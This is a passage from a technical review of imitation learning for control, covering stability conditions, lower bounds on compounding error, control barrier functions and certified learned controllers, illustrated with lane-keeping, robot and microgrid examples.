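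Tu and colleagues give a simple example in which an imitator can fail badly without the stability requirement. Two of the system's state variables double at each step unless the policy cancels them, and the demonstrator cancels both immediately. Each run has a one in n chance of starting with only the second variable nonzero, where n is the number of demonstrations, and otherwise starts with only the first nonzero. For large n, there is about a 37 per cent chance that no demonstration starts with the second variable nonzero. A policy that cancels the first variable and ignores the second then fits the demonstrations perfectly. If a run does start with the second variable nonzero, that variable doubles at every step under this policy and is about a million times its starting value after 20 steps. These rare runs make the expected total error over T steps at least 4(2^T − 1)/n. A stability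 requirement would rule out this policy even without a demonstration of such a run.

The demonstrator's stability can't replace the requirement because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a learned policy that destabilises the system produces disturbances that grow exponentially. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially even when the system is stable both on its own and under the demonstrator's control.

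The requirement is difficult to enforce. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, which here measures the gap between two runs and decreases at every step when there are no disturbances. The developer has to find such a function and check it throughout the region where the system may operate. Tu and colleagues, in their experiments, either replaced the requirement with a penalty in the training loss or left it out. They justified leaving it out with a test on a linear system, where enforcing it made a small difference, and only when the demonstrator was nearly unstable and data were scarce.

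### Experiments with more and less stable demonstrators

Tu and colleagues varied stability directly by raising p from 1 to 5 in a ten-dimensional version of the family above. Each method learned from 250 runs of 100 steps. The table gives the median distance between the final states of the demonstrator and the learned policy for each method, including DAgger, which uses on-policy data.

| p | Behaviour cloning | Behaviour cloning with stability penalty | DAgger |
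|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.335 | 0.149 | 0.318 |
| 3 | 1.128 | 0.829 | 0.764 |
| 5 | 2.067 | 1.899 | 0.948 |

All three methods ended further from the demonstrator when her stability was weaker. The penalty more than halved the distance at p = 1 but reduced it by only 8 per cent at p = 5, which is within the variation between repeated trials. DAgger, which uses on-policy data, was hardly better than behaviour cloning at p = 1 but ended less than half as far from the demonstrator at p = 5. The theory doesn't explain this advantage, because the paper's guarantee for its own on-policy method is weaker than its guarantee for behaviour cloning.

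A second experiment used a simulated Laikago, a four-legged robot, which had to walk sideways for 1,000 steps despite random pushes. The demonstrator was a controller that plans ahead with a simplified model of the robot's body. Faster walking made the demonstrator's closed loop less stable. Behaviour cloning policies were trained on 12 to 60 runs at target speeds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. At higher speeds, the policies fell sooner and ended further from the demonstrator's position. Extra demonstrations reduced the policies' average action error at 0.2 but not at 0.3 or 0.4.

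These results agree with the theory, but the robot experiment tests it only loosely. The researchers did not enforce stability in training, and they varied it only indirectly, through speed. The demonstrator also used the robot's body velocity, which the learned policy did not receive because legged robots usually can't measure it directly. Some of the difficulty at high speed may therefore come from this missing information.

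### From a small deviation to safety

A small deviation matters for safety because many measures of safety are themselves Lipschitz. Take the vehicle's clearance, its smallest distance from a parked car during the whole drive. If no position along the drive shifts by more than 0.2 metres, the clearance can't change by more than 0.2 metres. A demonstrator who always leaves half a metre then guarantees at least 0.3 metres for the imitator. Tu and colleagues state the general form for any function h of the trajectory with Lipschitz constant L_h:

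$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(\text{demonstrator}) - h(\text{learned})\| \;\le\; L_h\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|x^*_t - x_t\|.$$

One bound on the deviation covers every such measure h at once, including constraints on the state and measures that nobody had in mind during training. *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability* (2025) gives a reason to think that stability is the right condition for covering them all. It proves that incremental input-to-state stability is equivalent to the regularity of value functions when an adversary chooses the reward. A value function gives the total future reward from each state, and regularity limits how sharply it can change between nearby states.

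The argument depends on the demonstrator's safety margin. A millimetre can decide whether a collision occurs, so collision is not a Lipschitz function of the trajectory, and the argument has to use clearance instead. Controllers that minimise time or fuel often run at their limits, which leaves an imitator no room for even a small deviation. The argument doesn't apply to the disk agent, because there is no useful measure of distance between a command that deletes the right folder and one that deletes the wrong folder.

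The inequality also concerns an average over runs. Suppose the expected total deviation is 0.02 metres and the demonstrator's margin is 0.2 metres. The imitator might stray by 0.02 metres in every drive, which is harmless, or copy her perfectly in nine drives out of ten and leave the lane in the tenth. The average guarantees only that at most 10 per cent of drives end in a violation. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, the expected deviation must be 100 times smaller. This takes 10,000 times as many demonstrations by the formula for contracting systems, but only 100 times as many with discrete actions.

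An early version of the paper by Tu and colleagues directly tested safety limits. The demonstrator controlled a simulated unstable system with ten state variables, keeping each between −4 and 4 and each control input between −3 and 3. The researchers recorded the largest state and the largest input in each test run and reported the 90th percentile of both. After behaviour cloning from 200 demonstrations, these were 10.3 and 6.5, far outside the limits. With a training method that shifts in stages from the demonstrator's runs to the learned policy's own, both percentiles stayed within the limits once the method had more than 50 runs, though the worst tenth of runs may still have exceeded them.

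They also copied a controller for a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle. A barrier function, which certifies a safe set, kept the demonstrator's tilt below 0.4 radians. The staged method needed far fewer runs than behaviour cloning to learn a policy that approximately respected that limit, though the barrier function certified only the demonstrator.

### Copying how the demonstrator reacts

In *TaSIL*, Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that the stability requirement of Tu and colleagues is hard to enforce in practice. Their method, Taylor series imitation learning, requires only the demonstrator's loop to be stable. It also bounds the largest deviation at any step of a run, which is more useful for safety than a total averaged over runs.

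The argument starts with a tube around the demonstrator's path. In the lane example with ρ = 0.9, suppose the tube has a radius of 0.2 metres and the learned policy's action differs from the demonstrator's by at most 0.02 everywhere inside it. The vehicle then never leaves the tube. It starts on her path, and as long as it has stayed in the tube, every error so far has been at most 0.02. Stability limits the next deviation to 10 times the largest error, or 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 metres, so the vehicle is still in the tube one step later.

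Behaviour cloning tests the agreement only along the centre of the tube. A demonstrator might, for example, remove a tenth of any deviation at each step but never deviate in the recordings. Three learned policies each make an error of 0.01 metres per step when evaluated on her path, so they have the same behaviour-cloning loss. The first would correct deviations as she does, the second wouldn't react to them, and the third would steer further away. Their values of ρ are 0.9, 1 and 1.1, so after 50 steps they are 0.1, 0.5 and 11.6 metres from her path.

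What distinguishes them is the derivative of the policy, the rate at which the steering changes as the vehicle moves sideways. Taylor series imitation learning adds the difference in derivatives to the loss. In its first-order form, and up to a constant factor, it minimises the average over recorded runs of

$$\max_t \|\hat\pi(x^*_t) - \pi^*(x^*_t)\| + \max_t \|\partial_x\hat\pi(x^*_t) - \partial_x\pi^*(x^*_t)\|.$$

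Both parts use only the demonstrator's states. Together they predict how the policies compare slightly off her path, just as a curve's height and slope at one point predict its height nearby. When γ(w) is a constant γ times w, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the deviation never exceeds 8γ times the largest action error on the demonstrator's path, for any horizon, if two conditions hold. The derivatives must differ by at most 1/(4γ), and the action error on her path must be below a limit that is smaller when the derivatives change quickly.

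In the lane example γ is 10, so the derivatives have to agree to within 0.025. If the action error is at most 0.002 and the derivatives change by no more than about 0.3 per metre, the deviation is guaranteed to be at most 0.16 metres, which keeps the vehicle in its lane. This guarantee is cautious, since a direct calculation for policies whose steering is proportional to the deviation gives less than 0.03 metres.

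Pfrommer and colleagues also bound the probability that a new run strays too far. For a linear γ, and ignoring logarithms and constants, about 1/(rδ) demonstrations keep the largest deviation below r with probability at least 1 − δ. If the demonstrator always stays at least r inside the safe boundary, the probability of a violation is at most δ. Lowering this limit from one in ten to one in 1,000 takes 100 times as many demonstrations, as with discrete actions. The result assumes that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. A developer can't use the result to calculate how many demonstrations to collect, because the proof relies on a constant known only to be less than a million.

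How many derivatives the learner has to match depends on the demonstrator's stability. If halving a small disturbance reduces the deviation by more than half, plain behaviour cloning is enough once its error is small. If the deviation only halves, the learner must also match the first derivative, and less stable systems need higher ones. Pfrommer and colleagues tested this on a system with γ(w) = 5w^ν. The theory predicts that behaviour cloning works for exponents ν above 1, matching one derivative works for ν above 1/2, and matching two works for ν above 1/3. In the experiment, the methods began to perform markedly worse around these values.

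On four simulated walking and running tasks, adding the first derivative to behaviour cloning brought its average reward close to or above DAgger's, without any on-policy data. The researchers compared the methods by number of demonstrations, but each demonstration with derivatives contained far more information than usual. For the humanoid robot, with 376 state variables and 17 actions, the derivative adds 6,392 numbers to each recorded state. The researchers measured reward and did not count violations.

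A developer can compute a neural network controller's derivatives directly and estimate those of other controllers by querying them at nearby states. Neither method works on a human driver while she is driving. Pomerleau partly made up for this by using shifted camera images to teach the network how to steer from positions on either side of the recorded one.

Even an exact match of derivatives protects the imitator only in the system where the demonstrations were recorded. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, point out that the original method ignores uncertainty about the real system and includes no safety requirement in training. They add an adaptive controller that compensates for differences between the model and the real system as it runs. The controller guarantees a limit on how far the real states can spread from the predicted ones.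 They train the imitator to match the demonstrator across a region of that size around her path, using her derivatives to estimate her actions there, and add a safety term to the loss. They tested the method on a simulated drone that had to avoid unsafe regions in an uncertain environment.

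## Why can copying a stable demonstrator still produce an unstable policy?

A demonstrator may keep a system stable through corrections that never appear in her recordings, because she never lets the system drift far enough to need them. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed tasks of this kind in which the system settles down even without control, yet any smooth, deterministic imitator's error in use can exceed its error on the demonstrator's states by a factor exponential in the horizon T.

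### Two systems with identical demonstrations

The proof uses two systems, each with its own demonstrator. The state has two coordinates, x and y, and the action has two parts, u and v. With x′ and y′ for the values one step later, and one choice of the paper's parameter, the systems are

$$\text{System 1:}\quad x' = 1.25x + 0.375y + u, \qquad y' = -0.375x + 0.5y + v$$

$$\text{System 2:}\quad x' = -0.9375x + 0.375y + u, \qquad y' = 0.5y + v.$$

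Both return to zero if u and v are zero. In System 1, x would grow by 25 per cent per step if y stayed at zero. But a positive x pushes y down, and the lower y then pulls x back. The demonstrators act as follows:

$$\text{Demonstrator 1:}\quad u = -1.25x - 0.375y, \qquad v = 0.375x$$

$$\text{Demonstrator 2:}\quad u = 0.9375x - 0.375y, \qquad v = 0.$$

Each demonstrator, in her own system, brings x to zero in one step and halves y at every step. Suppose x is zero at the start of every recorded run. Both demonstrators then choose u = −0.375y and v = 0, x stays at zero, and y halves at every step. The two sets of recordings are identical, so a learner can't tell which system produced them, even with unlimited data.

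The recordings also do not show what to do when x is not zero. Close to zero, a smooth policy that fits them must be roughly u = ax − 0.375y, where the data do not determine a. The y terms cancel, leaving x′ = (1.25 + a)x in System 1 and x′ = (a − 0.9375)x in System 2. For deviations to shrink, a must lie between −2.25 and −0.25 in System 1, and between −0.0625 and 1.9375 in System 2. No value of a satisfies both conditions. The table shows the factor by which the size of x changes in one step.

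| Reaction a | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.25 (Demonstrator 1) | 0 | 2.19 |
| −0.156 (best compromise) | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 0 (no reaction to x) | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 0.9375 (Demonstrator 2) | 2.19 | 0 |

Even the best compromise enlarges a deviation about 7,800 times over 100 steps. The row for a = 0 shows how imitation can destabilise a stable system. The policy cancels the effect of y on x, which removes the mechanism that kept System 1 stable. Demonstrator 1 removes it too, but she replaces it with her own reaction to x, which did not appear in the demonstrations.

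A policy that does nothing leaves this mechanism in place and is stable in both systems, but it doesn't imitate the demonstrator. In System 1, starting from x = 0 and y = 1, the demonstrator holds x at zero, while under the policy that does nothing, x rises to about 1.18 before decaying. Doing nothing is therefore unsafe if x must stay below 0.2.

A policy that fits the recordings perfectly would never leave x = 0, so the example still needs a source of error. Simchowitz and colleagues start half of the runs in a separate region, where the right first action is a curved function of the state that the learner has to estimate. The demonstrator's first action takes the system exactly to zero, where it stays, so these runs don't show how she reacts to x either. The imitator's first action is slightly off and leaves a small x, which grows over later steps.

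### The size of the error

Let ε_n be the error that a good learner can reach on the demonstrator's states after n demonstrations. For any method that produces smooth policies, some task in the family gives an error in use of at least, up to a constant,

$$\min\left(1.05^T \varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right).$$

L limits how quickly the policy's average action can change with the state, and M limits how sharply that rate of change can vary. If ε_n falls as 1/n, every 47 extra steps require ten times as many demonstrations to keep the first term the same. The bound also holds for policies that add random noise, if the noise has the same distribution in every state.

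A second theorem shows that the imitator's cost reaches the same order as the bound with at least a fixed probability that doesn't depend on n or T, even though the demonstrator's cost is always zero. The large average therefore isn't due to just a few terrible runs, and the imitator would exceed a safety limit set below that cost in a substantial share of runs.

The result holds for any method that learns only from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning that knows the cost function. But it is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how common such tasks are. It is compatible with the guarantee for Taylor series imitation learning, because the demonstrator's derivatives would reveal the right value of a.

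### Ways to escape the result

The most direct remedy is to record the missing reaction. At x = 0.1 and y = 0, Demonstrator 1 would choose u = −0.125 and Demonstrator 2 would choose u = 0.094, so recording the action in one such state would tell them apart. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a general version for smooth policies and a demonstrator who stabilises the system. If the demonstrator's states spread smoothly over a region instead of lying on a thin line, the error of ordinary behaviour cloning when the learned policy is run grows only in proportion to T, even if the system is unstable on its own. Adding noise to the demonstrator's actions can provide this spread.

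A learner that knows the system's equations can also avoid this problem by considering only policies that stabilise the system, though finding them may take a lot of computation. In System 1, it would choose a value of a between −2.25 and −0.25.

A more complicated policy can also avoid the instability. In the example, the learner could alternate between the two demonstrators' reactions, with a = −1.25 on odd steps and a = 0.9375 on even steps. In either system, one of these reactions brings x to zero, so the deviation grows at most once, by a factor of more than two, before it disappears. A policy with memory could instead identify the system from how x responded to its last action. A policy without memory or a clock could switch reactions according to the size of x, in bands that get ever narrower near zero. A wrong reaction would then soon push x into a band where the policy uses the right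 one, but the policy would not be smooth near zero.

Randomness can help too, if it depends on the state. Suppose the policy chooses between the two reactions at random at each step, with equal probability. One reaction removes the deviation, and the other multiplies it by 2.19. A deviation of 0.001 exceeds 0.2 only after seven wrong choices in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 128. That is much better than certain exponential growth, but it would be an unacceptable accident rate for a vehicle. Most of these policies also need to know both candidate reactions in advance, so they mainly show where the theorem stops applying.

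Simchowitz and colleagues prove a separate theorem for systems that may be unstable without control but that the demonstrator stabilises. For any method that learns only from her ordinary demonstrations, there is such a task on which the error is at least of order 2^T ε_n, up to a fixed limit. This holds even for policies with memory, sudden switches and any kind of randomness. If ε_n falls as 1/n, each extra step doubles the number of demonstrations needed for the same error. The proof requires enough state variables, 43 for a horizon of 100, because in a one-dimensional system a policy can still find the right reaction by trial. Getting around the theorem requires either changing the data, for example by spreading out the demonstrations, or allowing further interaction.

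### What happened in simulation

To test whether trained networks fail in this way, the researchers simulated a four-dimensional version of System 1 with a milder parameter. Under a policy that doesn't react to x, x grows by 12.5 per cent per step, reaching about 43 times its initial size after 32 steps. They trained neural networks on 8,192 demonstrations and tested them from 80 starting states, in runs of up to 32 steps. They measured failure by the largest deviation in the direction that the demonstrator keeps at zero.

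Errors grew under ordinary behaviour cloning, and its performance in use worsened during training even as its loss on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions caused larger deviations at first, but these did not accumulate, and by the end random actions did better than all the learned policies. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better than ordinary behaviour cloning. They improved further when they executed several predicted actions before observing the state again (action chunking). The simulation used a system built to be difficult, and only one of the two candidates, so it shows that the failure can occur in practice but not how often.

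Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that complex policies may help even when the demonstrator is simple. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested what makes generative policies successful on 28 robot-learning benchmarks. Generative policies clearly outperformed ordinary regression on only a few tasks, mostly ones that needed high precision. In one comparison, generative policies succeeded in 78 per cent of runs and regression in 58 per cent. When data from a deterministic policy replaced the human demonstrations, generative policies still did better, with 72 per cent against 64 per cent.

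This supports the idea that complex policies can help when imitating simple demonstrators, but the benefit probably didn't come from choosing actions randomly. Removing the randomness when the policy acted barely changed its success rate, and a deterministic policy that refined its prediction in two steps did about as well. Pan and colleagues attribute the benefit to combining noise during training with this stepwise refinement.

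### Why the discrete guarantees do not carry over

The limit eT fails for real-valued actions because even a learner with many examples may never match the demonstrator exactly. Suppose the right steering angle is an unknown function of one number between 0 and 1, and the function's slope is at most 1. From n exact examples, a learner can come within about 1/n of the right angle. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that in the worst case its probability of choosing exactly the right angle is zero, so the disagreement rate e is 1.

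Foster and colleagues' bound on whole runs has the same problem. If the steering of two deterministic policies always differs by a millionth of a degree, they have no complete run in common, so the squared Hellinger distance between them is 2, its maximum.

Rounding each action to one of a finite list makes exact agreement possible again, but the system can magnify the rounding error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* gives conditions under which the resulting loss of reward grows no faster than T². The system must be stable around the demonstrator's path, so that small changes to her actions cause only small changes in later states, even without correction. The probabilities of the policy's actions must also change only slightly between nearby states, so that a policy slightly off the demonstrator's path usually takes the same action it would have taken on it.

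How the actions are rounded also matters. Dividing the range of actions into small bins limits the rounding error everywhere. Some developers instead train a network to find a good list of actions for the recorded data. The paper constructs a stable system with a smooth demonstrator where such a list is very accurate on the states the demonstrator visits, but the rounded policy still loses a fixed share of the total reward. More demonstrations don't help, because the rounding causes this loss even when the policy reproduces the rounded actions perfectly.

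### Leaving the corrections to a low-level controller

The missing reaction can come from a controller rather than the demonstrator. In *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2023), the learner predicts short sequences of simple controllers instead of raw actions. For a vehicle, such a controller would specify a path and how strongly to steer back towards it. Many robots already have similar controllers, which move an arm to a commanded position and hold it there. Engineers can also calculate them from a simulator whose derivatives they can compute.

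The method adds noise to the recorded states during training and, unusually, adds the same noise to the observed state when the policy acts. This makes the policy's choices change gradually between nearby states, even if the demonstrator sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. The theorem limits the probability that the imitator's state differs from the demonstrator's by more than ε at a given step. Up to factors that depend on the stability of the low-level controllers, the limit is

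$$T\varepsilon + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} W_t.$$

W_t measures how far the imitator's distribution of controllers is from the demonstrator's at step t, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The bound has no term that grows exponentially with T, and the demonstrator doesn't have to be stable, deterministic or available to answer questions. But the imitator must be very accurate. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the first term is 0.1, and keeping the second below 0.1 requires a total error of less than one ten-millionth. Because the bound applies to each step separately, the probability of at least one large deviation during a run can be higher than the bound for any single step.

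With both low-level controllers and added noise, a policy for a simulated drone trained on one demonstration outperformed a policy trained on ten with neither, though its results varied widely between training runs. Without the controllers, adding noise quickly made performance worse.

### Why held-out loss cannot certify safety

In the two-system example, the policy with a = 0 has the same loss on held-out demonstrations whichever system produced them. Its deviations shrink by 6 per cent per step in System 2 but grow by 25 per cent per step in System 1. A developer can't determine whether the deviations will shrink or grow from a score that depends only on these recordings, even with unlimited data.

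Nearly identical policies can also perform very differently in the same system while their held-out losses barely differ. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, trained networks to imitate a simulated two-legged walker. They made the task easy for the learner by using 900 training demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, a deterministic demonstrator and a network that could represent the demonstrator's policy. From one training update to the next, the reward could still change by more than half its maximum, while the behaviour-cloning loss changed by less than 1 per cent of its range.

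The researchers traced these swings to the small random batches of data used in each update. The walker's motion magnified the effects of these batches. The swings persisted even with fresh demonstrations at every update, so a shortage of data did not cause them. Larger batches and smaller updates reduced the swings but slowed training. Averaging the network's weights over recent updates worked best and never reduced performance in their experiments. Two of the other simulated robots had much milder swings, so the size of the problem depends on the system. The researchers found similar sensitivity in a small language model, where neighbouring versions could continue the same children's story differently, although this does not show that the differences were harmful.

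A developer therefore has to test the exact weights that will be deployed. If one version passes 3,000 complete runs without a violation, that is only weak evidence about a version trained for a few more updates, even if their losses are almost equal.

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) compared several policies over 930 runs on a low-cost physical robot arm that had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. The type of policy with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96 per cent of its runs, the arm never left its resting position. Held-out demonstrations could not reveal this failure because the demonstrator always moved. Failing to move is usually harmless for an arm, but it may be dangerous for a vehicle in the middle of a junction.

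Comparing errors across all the policies is slightly unfair, because Cowling measured them over different numbers of future actions. Two pretrained models, SmolVLA and π0.5, can be compared more fairly because their errors were measured over the same 50 actions. After training on 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA had a held-out error of 4.98 and succeeded in 38 per cent of runs, while π0.5 had an error of 5.11 and succeeded in 73 per cent. Almost all of the difference in success came from how often the arm started moving. Among the runs in which SmolVLA did start, versions with a lower held-out error usually succeeded more often (rank correlation −0.81), so held-out error can help a developer decide which policies to try on the robot.

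## When can a learned controller be proved to stay inside a safe set?

To prove that a vehicle never leaves its lane, control engineers often use a rule that limits how fast it may approach the edge of the safe set. A vehicle that always obeys the rule cannot cross the edge.

Let x be the vehicle's sideways position in metres to the right of the lane centre, and suppose it leaves the lane when x exceeds 0.2. The remaining distance is h(x) = 0.2 − x. (The left edge works the same way.) As a simplification, let the policy choose the sideways speed u directly. The rule is

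$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h.$$

For α = 1 per second, this means u ≤ h. The vehicle may approach the line at up to 10 centimetres per second when 10 centimetres away, and at up to 1 centimetre per second when 1 centimetre away. At the line it must stop or move back. Even if the policy always chooses the highest allowed speed, the distance shrinks as h(0)e^(−t) and never reaches zero.

A control barrier function is a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and for which some available action satisfies the inequality at every state in the set. If the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, the requirement is

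$$\sup_u \; \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The left side is the fastest rate at which any action can increase h, and α is now any increasing function with α(0) = 0. The distance to the line doesn't qualify as h for a real vehicle, because a vehicle has to turn before it can move sideways. If it is a centimetre from the line and heading towards it, there may be no steering angle that prevents a crossing. A suitable h must therefore take the heading into account, and checking it requires a model of how the vehicle moves.

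### A demonstrator with a margin

A demonstrator who only just satisfies the inequality leaves no room for copying errors. Suppose instead that she stays below the permitted speed by a margin m, so her sideways speed is h − m. At the line, where h = 0, she moves back at speed m.

The learned policy can differ from her by up to M at the recorded states. At other states, the nearest recording is up to r metres away, and both policies may change over that distance. If the learned policy changes by at most L per metre and hers by at most L*, the total error is at most

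$$E = M + (L + L^*)\,r.$$

At the line, the learned policy moves the vehicle outwards at no more than E − m, so the vehicle stays in its lane if m ≥ E. For example, suppose M is 3 centimetres per second, both policies change by at most 1 centimetre per second per centimetre, and the nearest recording is at most 1 centimetre away. Then E is 5 centimetres per second. With a margin of 6, the vehicle moves back from the line at 1 centimetre per second or faster. With a margin of 3, it may cross the line, but 2 centimetres beyond it the demonstrator's rule would steer the vehicle back at 5 centimetres per second, enough to cancel the error. The vehicle therefore stays inside a slightly larger set, provided the same error limit holds in the extra 2 centimetres.

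Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022), in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, prove a general version for policies that act on camera images. Their demonstrator is a controller that knows the true state. It starts from an ordinary and possibly unsafe control rule and picks the closest action that satisfies a stricter inequality:

$$\nabla h\cdot(f + gu) \ge -\alpha(h) + \varphi\,\|\nabla h\cdot g\|^2 + a + b\,\|u\|.$$

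The constants φ, a and b set the margin. The theorem also requires that every point on the boundary lies within r₁ of a recorded state, that the learned policy matches the demonstrator to within M on the recorded states, and that its action changes by at most L per unit of distance near the boundary. If the margin is large enough, a system that starts in the safe set never leaves the set where

$$h(x) \ge \alpha^{-1}\!\left(-\frac{(Lr + M)^2}{2\varphi}\right).$$

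Here r is r₁ plus the width of the strip around the boundary where the bounds hold. If α(h) = h, φ = 2 and Lr + M = 0.2, then h can fall to −0.01 at worst.

A run can leave the set only by crossing its boundary, and the recordings cover the boundary. Inside the set, errors can compound and take the vehicle along a different route without making it unsafe. This argument therefore doesn't need the learned policy to stay near the demonstrator's path, unlike arguments from incremental stability.

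Ordinary driving would not produce such recordings, because a careful driver seldom touches the edge of her lane. Cosner and colleagues instead placed simulated systems at grid points along the boundary and recorded what the controller would do there. They trained networks of about 3.4 million parameters to balance a pendulum within 45 degrees of upright and to keep a car on a race track. Both systems stayed inside the original safe set in tests from many starting points, though the pendulum runs lasted only one second and the car runs three. The researchers found the car's Lipschitz constants hard to estimate and used a margin that was probably much smaller than the theorem requires, so the car's results are evidence from simulation and not an application of the proof.

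The number of recordings needed also grows steeply with the number of state variables. If the safe set is a cube and the recordings divide each side into 100 parts, covering the boundary takes about 400 recordings for two state variables, 8 million for four and 120 billion for six. Even a simple model of lane keeping has four: the sideways offset, the heading error and the rate at which each changes. The number of pixels in the camera image doesn't affect the count when each state produces one image, but changes in light or traffic increase it because the same state can then produce many images.

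### Learning the barrier function from safe runs

Cosner and colleagues assume that an engineer has already found h, which is often the hardest part. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn h from safe runs, which may come from a human driver. Their method treats a thin shell around the region the demonstrator visited as unsafe, even though nobody has crashed there. It then searches for a smooth function that is clearly positive well inside the visited region and clearly negative in the shell, and for which the demonstrator's recorded actions satisfy the barrier inequality with some margin.

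That margin extends the result from the recorded states to the states between them. Suppose the recorded actions satisfy the inequality by at least γ, and the difference between its two sides changes by at most L_q per unit of distance. The inequality then holds throughout the visited region if every point there is within γ/L_q of a recorded state. In one test with two state variables, γ was 0.01 and every point was within about 0.017 of a recorded state, so this condition is met if L_q is at most about 0.6. Robey and colleagues checked all the conditions of their theorem on this system.

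The certified region can't extend beyond the states the demonstrator visited. If a driver always keeps to the middle of the road, the region is only a narrow strip along the middle. Robey and colleagues advise demonstrators to show how to move away from danger, because such actions increase h quickly and satisfy the inequality by a wider margin. Their method also requires the system's equations of motion, both to check the inequality during training and to choose safe actions later.

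Lindemann, Robey and colleagues relax this requirement in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021). Their method works with an imperfect model of the system and an imperfect estimate of its state from camera images, if the developer can bound the error of each. Larger error bounds make the inequality stricter. They tested the method in a driving simulator. On a real road, the proof would no longer apply if fog pushed the error in the position estimate above its stated bound.

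More recent methods need less information in the recordings. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) combines barrier functions with methods that infer constraints. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) learns a barrier function from unlabeled observations of a demonstrator. In a simulated navigation task, the method was safer than standard methods that infer a reward from demonstrations.

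### Building the proof into the training or the demonstrator

A developer can also restrict the learner to policies that come with a safety proof. Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020) do this in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* for linear systems whose equations are known exactly. They look for a Lyapunov function, which here is a weighted measure of the state's distance from its target that decreases at every step. The states where this measure is at most 1 form an ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid fits inside the permitted limits, a run that starts in the ellipsoid stays within those limits.

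The neural network makes this difficult because it is not linear. Yin and colleagues use the fact that each neuron's activation function lies between two straight lines. For inputs between −1 and 1, for example, tanh(v) lies between 0.76v and v. A proof that holds for every function between the lines also holds for the network. Training alternates between fitting the demonstrations and finding an ellipsoid, bringing the two results closer until they agree.

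In a lane-keeping example, giving the ellipsoid more weight raised the measure of its size from 543 to 663, but the policy copied the demonstrator less accurately. In an aircraft example, the learned policies had larger certified regions than the demonstrator, so a copy can be provably safe in more states than the original. For large networks, however, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the computation needed to find the ellipsoid by up to 64, and the examples used two layers of 10 or 16 neurons. Yin and colleagues also did not account for errors in the model, although a real vehicle is only approximately linear.

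*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of training to wind turbines that support a small power grid. When demand jumps, the turbines must supply extra power to keep the grid's frequency from falling below a limit. The demonstrator is an optimiser that uses as little turbine power as possible, so it lets the frequency fall right to the limit. The training enforced stability but relied on imitation to keep the frequency within the limit. In a simplified model of the grid, the learned controller's small errors therefore sometimes carried the frequency slightly below the limit. Kamal and colleagues consider such brief violations unlikely to trigger a power cut, and suggest setting a more cautious limit for the demonstrator.

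In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) build the margin into the demonstrator, a model predictive controller. Such a controller uses a model to plan several actions ahead, carries out the first and then plans again. A network that copies it can act much faster. In the lane-keeping example of Yin and colleagues, the network took about 0.01 seconds to make 500 decisions and the predictive controller took 0.38. Hertneck and colleagues make the predictive controller plan with tighter limits than the real ones, so that the system stays safe even if every action is wrong by up to some amount η. The network is then safe if its error stays below η. This method requires a model of the system, but the network can have any structure.

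The error can be checked by testing the network on random samples and using Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the true success rate is likely to be below the measured one. After 23,000 independent tests without a failure, the inequality gives 99 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 per cent. The proof shows that a small error implies safety, but the evidence that the error is small is statistical. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) reports such a validation, in which the network succeeded on 97.99 per cent of 35,000 test trajectories and failed on about 700.

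*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) also uses Lipschitz bounds on the network and the predictive controller, which limit how much the two can differ between sampled states. The method has to exclude states where the predictive controller's action doesn't change smoothly. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) applies this kind of certified imitation to a physical vehicle.

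### Correcting unsafe actions

If the developer can't prove that the network's own actions are safe, a final step called a safety layer can replace only the unsafe ones. In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (2023), for example, the controller keeps a safe backup plan and uses it whenever the network's plan would break a limit.

Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, design a safety layer for highway driving. An action counts as safe if the car could still avoid a collision afterwards by emergency braking or swerving, whatever the other drivers do within assumed limits on their speed and acceleration. The layer divides the possible actions into small boxes and checks each box. If the network proposes an action in an unsafe box, the layer moves the action to the nearest safe box. If the layer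 finds no safe box, the car carries out the last emergency manoeuvre found to be safe.

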